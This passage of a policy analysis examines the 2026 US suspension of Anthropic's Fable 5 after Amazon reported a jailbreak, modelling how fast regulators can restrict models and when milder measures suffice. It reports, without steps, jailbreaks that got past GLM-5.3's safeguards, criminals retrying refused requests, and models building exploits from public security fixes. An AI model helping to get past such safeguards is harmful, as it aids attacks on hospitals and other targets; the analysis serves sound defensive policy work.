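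These terms have some of the parts of a conditional licence:

| Part of a conditional licence | Equivalent in this case |
|---|---|
| Duties on the developer | Early access, reporting and work on standards |
| Events that trigger a review | None published |
| Measures short of a ban | Mythos 5 for listed organisations, from June 26 |
| Burden of proof | On Anthropic, but with no published standard to meet |
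| Expiry date | None announced |
| Appeal | Negotiation or a lawsuit |

The arrangement most resembled a licence between June 26 and June 30, when Lutnick could change the list of permitted Mythos 5 users. After that there was no licence to amend, but Anthropic still restored Mythos 5 only to organisations that the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The agreement seems to depend on the threat of another letter, since Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't cooperate.

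Four House members from both parties had asked Lutnick for much of the missing information on June 18. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they requested the technical evidence, a comparison with other models, the criteria for restoring access and the name of whoever would decide.

### Whether the government was right to act first

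The case for acting first is stronger than it looks in hindsight, after the retests. The warning came from a competent company with billions of dollars invested in Anthropic's success. Anthropic itself had said that the model's hacking skills were too dangerous to release to the public without safeguards, and by its own count it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If the safeguards had really failed, attackers could have done irreversible damage within hours, whereas the government could end a suspension at any time.

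That argument justifies a short suspension better than a long one. Within three days of the order, Moussouris had described the paper as routine defensive work and the open letter had named other models that could reproduce the findings. Both made a serious danger seem less likely, but Fable 5 stayed offline for another two weeks. A narrower measure might also have been enough. Anthropic could perhaps have diverted every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 for a few days and left the rest of the service running.

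Anthropic's main objection was that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because no developer can prevent them all. If 20 skilled teams independently attacked a new model, and each had a 30% chance of finding a narrow jailbreak in the first week, the chance that at least one would succeed is 99.9%. A regulator that recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak would therefore recall nearly every new model, and the recalls would not help identify the dangerous ones.

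One official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos, so the policy would affect only the strongest models. This reasoning is coherent, but it makes the model's underlying capability the reason for the recall, and Amazon had not shown that its technique gave users access to that capability. The government eventually let Fable 5 return with safeguards that Anthropic acknowledged were imperfect, and GPT-5.6 Sol went on public sale on July 9.

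The government went from a warning to a worldwide shutdown in about a day, far faster than drug regulators usually act. Settling what Anthropic had to change then took 18 days. An agreed severity scale would probably have shortened the argument, because it would have required both sides to check first whether weaker models could do the same thing. Anthropic was already claiming on June 12 that they could, and CAISI could have tested that claim over the weekend.

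The speed may also make companies less willing to report jailbreaks in future. According to Nolan, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that employees were joking that their company had "snitched". A company that finds a jailbreak in a partner's model now knows that telling an official could cut off everyone's access to it, including that of its own staff and customers.

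## Whether a discovery can change a decision before the harm is done

The US government cut off access to Fable 5 three days after Anthropic released it. Whether this quick response came soon enough depends on what attackers could have done in the meantime. It would have been too late if a criminal had found the jailbreak on the first day. The shutdown would also have protected almost nobody if an equally capable model had been free to download.

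### What the feedback time has to beat

As a formula, the feedback time is:

F = time to find + time to confirm + time to report + time to decide + time to take effect

Two other times, also counted from the model's release, determine how much a discovery can achieve. The attack time, A, is how long it takes someone who intends harm to find the capability and start using it. The substitute time, S, is how long it takes for an equal capability to become available from a model the regulator can't reach, such as an open-weight model or one hosted abroad.

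If F is shorter than A, the restriction arrives before any misuse. If F falls between A and S, attackers use the capability for F − A days, and the restriction then stops them until day S. If F is longer than S, attackers who lose access can switch to the substitute. Suppose misuse does the same damage every day from day A. When F falls between A and S, the restriction prevents this share of the damage that attackers could have done only with this model:

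share prevented = (S − F) / (S − A)

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the time lag between closed and open-weight models as "preparation time" for defenders. Those with the best closed models can act before others get similar capabilities without the safeguards.

Nobody can measure the attack time directly, because attackers don't announce what they have found, but a simple model of a race shows what matters. Suppose 20 honest searchers and five attackers, all equally skilled, are looking for the same capability, and each has a 1-in-500 chance of finding it on any given day. The honest group needs 25 days on average and the attackers need 100, so the chance that an honest searcher finds it first is 20/25, or 80%. The remaining steps then take d days, and the chance that no attacker finds it during those days is about e^(−d/100). The chance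 that the restriction beats the attackers is therefore:

(20/25) × e^(−d/100)

The chance that a discovery changes a decision before the harm is done is 78% if the steps after the discovery take three days, 69% if they take 15, and 33% if they take 90. Doubling the number of honest searchers would raise the 33% only to 36%, so a larger bounty programme would do little to make up for slow decisions.

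### How long the steps have taken

The drug, vaccine and AI cases differ greatly in speed. The drug figures below are for withdrawals, but first safety actions, such as new warnings, came sooner.

| Product | Release to first warning | Warning to decision | Release to changed access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs (rofecoxib, Makena, median for withdrawn drugs) | 1 to 8 years | 3 to 4 years | 5 to 12 years |
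| Vaccines (RotaShield, Johnson & Johnson) | Up to 10 months | About 2 weeks for RotaShield | 45 days to 11 months |
| Hosted AI models (Fable 5) | 2 days | 1 day | 3 days |

The AI row covers a single case, in which conditions were unusually favourable for a fast response. Amazon only had to show that a safeguard had failed, and its chief executive could contact a cabinet member directly.

A missed capability would probably take longer, and no public case appears to show one completing all five steps. AISI published its Zero Energy results 89 days after GPT-6 Astra went on sale.

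### Three models with the same discovery

If a capability takes 30 days to find, five to confirm and two to report, and the decision takes seven days to make and one to put into effect, the feedback time is 45 days. If the finder also has to wait 90 days for a quarterly review, it is 135 days. In both examples, attackers find the capability on day 30.

| Model | Substitute time | Damage prevented, F = 45 days | Damage prevented, F = 135 days |
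|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with a one-year lead | 365 days | 96% | 69% |
| Hosted, with rivals four months behind | 120 days | 83% | None |
| Open-weight, published on day 12 | 12 days (its own copies) | None | None |

For the model with a one-year lead, the restriction on day 45 comes after 15 days of misuse and prevents the other 320 days. Even the slow version, with its 90-day wait, is worth having in that case. When rivals are four months behind, the fast version still prevents most of the damage, but the slow version is useless.

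The regulator in the second example cannot restrict the rival models. If a domestic company hosts a rival model, the regulator can restrict that model too, which lengthens the substitute time. To do so, it has to test competitors' models for a capability as soon as someone finds it in one model. Anthropic ran this kind of comparison after Amazon's report, although it wanted to show that its own model added nothing.

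In the third example, the weights have been public for 33 days when the decision takes effect, so only a decision not to publish them could have prevented the damage. If the developer had hosted the model for 60 days before publishing the weights, it would have had 15 days left to cancel publication.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag between closed and open-weight models is the best available estimate of how long it takes for a substitute for a leading hosted model to appear. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag by counting back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes a similar comparison for general ability. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are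 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models.

| Skill and source | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at publication |
| General (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at publication |
| General (Epoch AI) | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
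| Hacking (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag also depends on the date of the comparison and the choice of test. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, but 93 days behind on December 3, because no better open-weight model had appeared. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may tune their models to public tests, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

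For hacking, four to seven months is a reasonable working figure. If feedback takes 45 days, restricting a leading hosted model would be useful for the remaining two and a half to five and a half months or so.

An average can still mislead about a particular capability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks by itself, as Mythos Preview can. Z.ai released it in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both models can build this kind of attack, but that doesn't show they are equally skilled. Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests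 of other open-weight models.

The substitute time can also be much shorter than the lag. If the discovery is a better set of tools or prompts, it may work on open-weight models the same day. Publishing the method can then give attackers a substitute, even if the developer has already restricted the hosted model.

### The days before the weights are public

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on October 23, 12 days before it published the weights. Testers can do a lot in that time with existing tests. For example, a dozen parallel runs on the Zero Energy test network would fit into a few days. But AISI needed five months to build that network, so 12 days is far too short to design a similar test for a new kind of danger.

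An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, shows that a fast test is not enough. Moonshot launched it on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. According to Forkast, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, a week after the launch, and found that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from carrying out offensive hacking tasks. Moonshot still published the weights four days later, on July 27. The two institutes could test the model and publish a warning, but they had no power to delay the release.

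Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot did change the next version by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%, so the released version kept about five sixths of the improvement.

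Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models could do. By its own measurements it succeeded, because attackers could already use DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which scored higher on this test, at 85.7%. Someone might still be able to restore the lost skill by training Kimi K3.1 Pro on the missing material, and Moonshot's scores don't show whether that would work.

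Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model further, as an attacker might, on biology tasks with web access and on hacking exercises, and then measured its capabilities. The retrained version still scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its High risk level. Such retraining is a better test for an open-weight model than checking whether it refuses requests, since anyone can train the refusals away. But the result is a lower bound on what attackers could achieve, because they may later have better data or methods.

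Openly released weights stay available for years, so the developer has to allow for capabilities that could be added by methods nobody has invented yet. The safety buffer should therefore be larger for an open-weight model than for a hosted model with the same score.

A licence could also require a minimum period of hosted access before the weights are published, longer than the expected feedback time. This would burden legitimate users. AISI notes that open weights let people keep their data private, adapt a model and rely on a version that the provider can't change, and that some safety research needs them. A 60-day wait would delay these benefits but not remove them. Enforcing the wait would be harder. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the voluntary US framework does not appear to cover open models so far, and several of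 the strongest come from Chinese companies.

### Attackers with cheap models

Criminals can carry out many attacks without the best AI model. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated hacking software with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. They exploited familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

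An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike described one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and asked the model for a way in, without telling it how to look. After 90 minutes, the model had found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's software handled database queries. The analyst said that criminals refused by an older open model could often just start a new session and try again.

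Substitutes are already available for attacks like these, so restricting a leading hosted model would barely affect them. Resellers are also a problem, because a regulator may think it can restrict access to a hosted model while criminals buy that access through accounts the developer hasn't identified.

Falling prices make this worse. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later. At those prices, $1,000 would buy 80 attempts with Claude and about 3,600 with DeepSeek. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models within a year. An attacker with such a card can run these models without an account with any provider.

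More difficult attacks are also becoming affordable. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model identified the flaws behind the fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Publishing a fix can therefore reduce the time it takes to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. A public report that a model has a dangerous capability can also speed up attacks, so developers should normally put restrictions in place before publishing the details.

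### Preparing something milder than a shutdown

A developer can decide faster if it has prepared several possible responses. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out five classes of response for hosted models:

| Response | Examples | Who keeps access |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block suspicious accounts, or admit only approved ones | Approved users |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Everyone, at a slower rate |
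| Limit capabilities | Filter answers, shorten the text the model can consider, stop customers from training it further | Everyone, with a weaker model |
| Restrict uses | Disconnect tools, or ban high-stakes applications | Everyone outside the banned uses |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, switch off its servers or destroy it | Nobody |

A developer can combine usage limits with exemptions for approved customers. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises its limit on prompts per hour, and users discover that the model can now run as an agent for long periods. Some use it for political sabotage and industrial spying. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, and lifts it several months later, after identifying the attackers.

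In the other scenario, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that get past a hosted model's filters. The company considers keeping the hosted model available to approved customers. But the leaked model could also help attackers break into those customers' accounts, so the company shuts the hosted model down for everyone.

These responses need preparation. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to decide in advance what triggers a response and who can order it, and to agree with customers that it may happen. Customers in critical services also need a fallback. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that the developer needs continuous logging and monitoring to know when a trigger has occurred.

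Without such preparation in June, Anthropic had to shut out everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality.

Shutting down a model also does more harm as people come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. The same response to a discovery can do far more damage to customers in a model's sixth month than in its first week. The scheme also assumes that the developer still controls access. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models because nobody could enforce most of the restrictions on them.

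### When weak evidence is enough

A regulator that waits for certainty adds to the feedback time, but acting on every rumour would needlessly harm honest users. The rule for temporary restrictions is to act if p, the chance that the report is right, times the harm H exceeds C, the burden of the restriction. To make this rule more useful, the regulator should include in H only the harm that the restriction would prevent, and should compare each response with the next milder one.

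Suppose that, if a report is correct, the model is causing $100 million of damage a day. The developer can send all security questions to a weaker model, which would stop 80% of the damage and cost users $2 million a day, or shut the model down, which would stop all the damage and cost $20 million a day.

| Choice | Worthwhile if | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Divert instead of doing nothing | p × $80 million > $2 million | 2.5% |
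| Shut down instead of doing nothing | p × $100 million > $20 million | 20% |
| Shut down instead of diverting | p × $20 million > $18 million | 90% |

If the report has a 30% chance of being right, a shutdown looks justified when the only other option is to do nothing. But if diversion is also possible, a shutdown prevents only $20 million more in harm a day than diversion and costs $18 million more, so the regulator would need to be 90% sure the report is right to justify it. This is the strongest practical reason to prepare milder responses before anyone needs them.

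The calculation includes the full cost of a restriction because honest users lose access even if the report is right. A regulator could instead count only the cost of a wrongful withdrawal, (1 − p) × C. The chance that the report is right would then need to be about 17%, rather than 20%, to justify a shutdown over doing nothing, which makes little practical difference.

Whether attackers can switch to another model matters much more. If they could do 90% of the damage with a substitute, diversion would prevent only $8 million of damage a day, and it would be worthwhile only if the report had at least a 25% chance of being right. A shutdown would prevent at most $10 million of damage a day at a cost of $20 million, so it would not be worthwhile even if the report were certainly right.

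The restriction should last only until the next informative test. Suppose there is initially a 10% chance that the reported capability is real, and a two-day retest would reproduce a real capability 90% of the time and appear to confirm a false report 10% of the time. If the retest appears to confirm the report, the chance rises to 50%, and the regulator should keep diverting questions while it investigates further. If the retest doesn't, the chance falls to about 1.2%, below the 2.5% needed to justify diversion, and the developer can restore normal service.

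One objection is that nobody knows the harm to within a factor of ten. If it were $10 million a day instead of $100 million, diversion would be justified only at a 25% chance, so the initial 10% would be too low. The rule can't settle a disagreement about the size of the harm, but both sides can use it to identify which estimate they disagree about. A regulator should also include in C the risk that an excessive response discourages future reports.

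For open weights, the same rule favours waiting before publication, because a developer can end a delay at any time but can't undo publication. Suppose publication would cause $1 billion of damage if a report is right, and a 30-day delay to check it would cost users $30 million. If the check would reliably show whether the report is right, a 3% chance that it is right is enough to justify the delay. That assumes no equally capable model is already free to download. On Moonshot's exploit test, a model that was already free to download performed as well as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so delaying Kimi K3.1 Pro because of that skill would have prevented little harm.

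### What a late discovery is still worth

A discovery that comes too late to restrict one model can still improve the tests for the next. New models usually keep their predecessors' skills, so a capability found in one version will probably be present in the next, and testers can reuse the tools and prompts that revealed it. A regulator can also use the finding to set conditions for the next licence, such as requiring the developer to repeat the test on the new model with at least the same token budget.

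Feedback time matters a great deal because developers now replace models so quickly. According to Raschka's figures, Fable 5 was released on June 9 and Fable 5.1 followed 84 days later, on September 1. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 69 days after first giving access to GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after that. A discovery with a feedback time of 45 days can affect both the current model and the next one. One that takes 135 days will usually miss the next release as well, but can still arrive in time for the one after.

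The discovery also gives defenders a reason to hurry. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on December 1, the same day as AISI's Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the advice as exposing less to the internet and installing security updates within hours. This advice applies whichever model an attacker uses, so it remains useful once attackers can use a substitute model.

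Project Glasswing gave its members about four months to find and fix flaws before GLM-5.3 came out. Software makers are still fixing flaws in large numbers. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's head as saying that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Some defenders also use open models. The Next Web reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach.

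Extra time helps some people more than others. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. If a hospital needs 60 days to install an important update, a warning 30 days before attackers get a capability leaves it exposed for a month. Regulators could shorten that exposure by telling hospitals and their software suppliers about a confirmed capability privately, before the public announcement.
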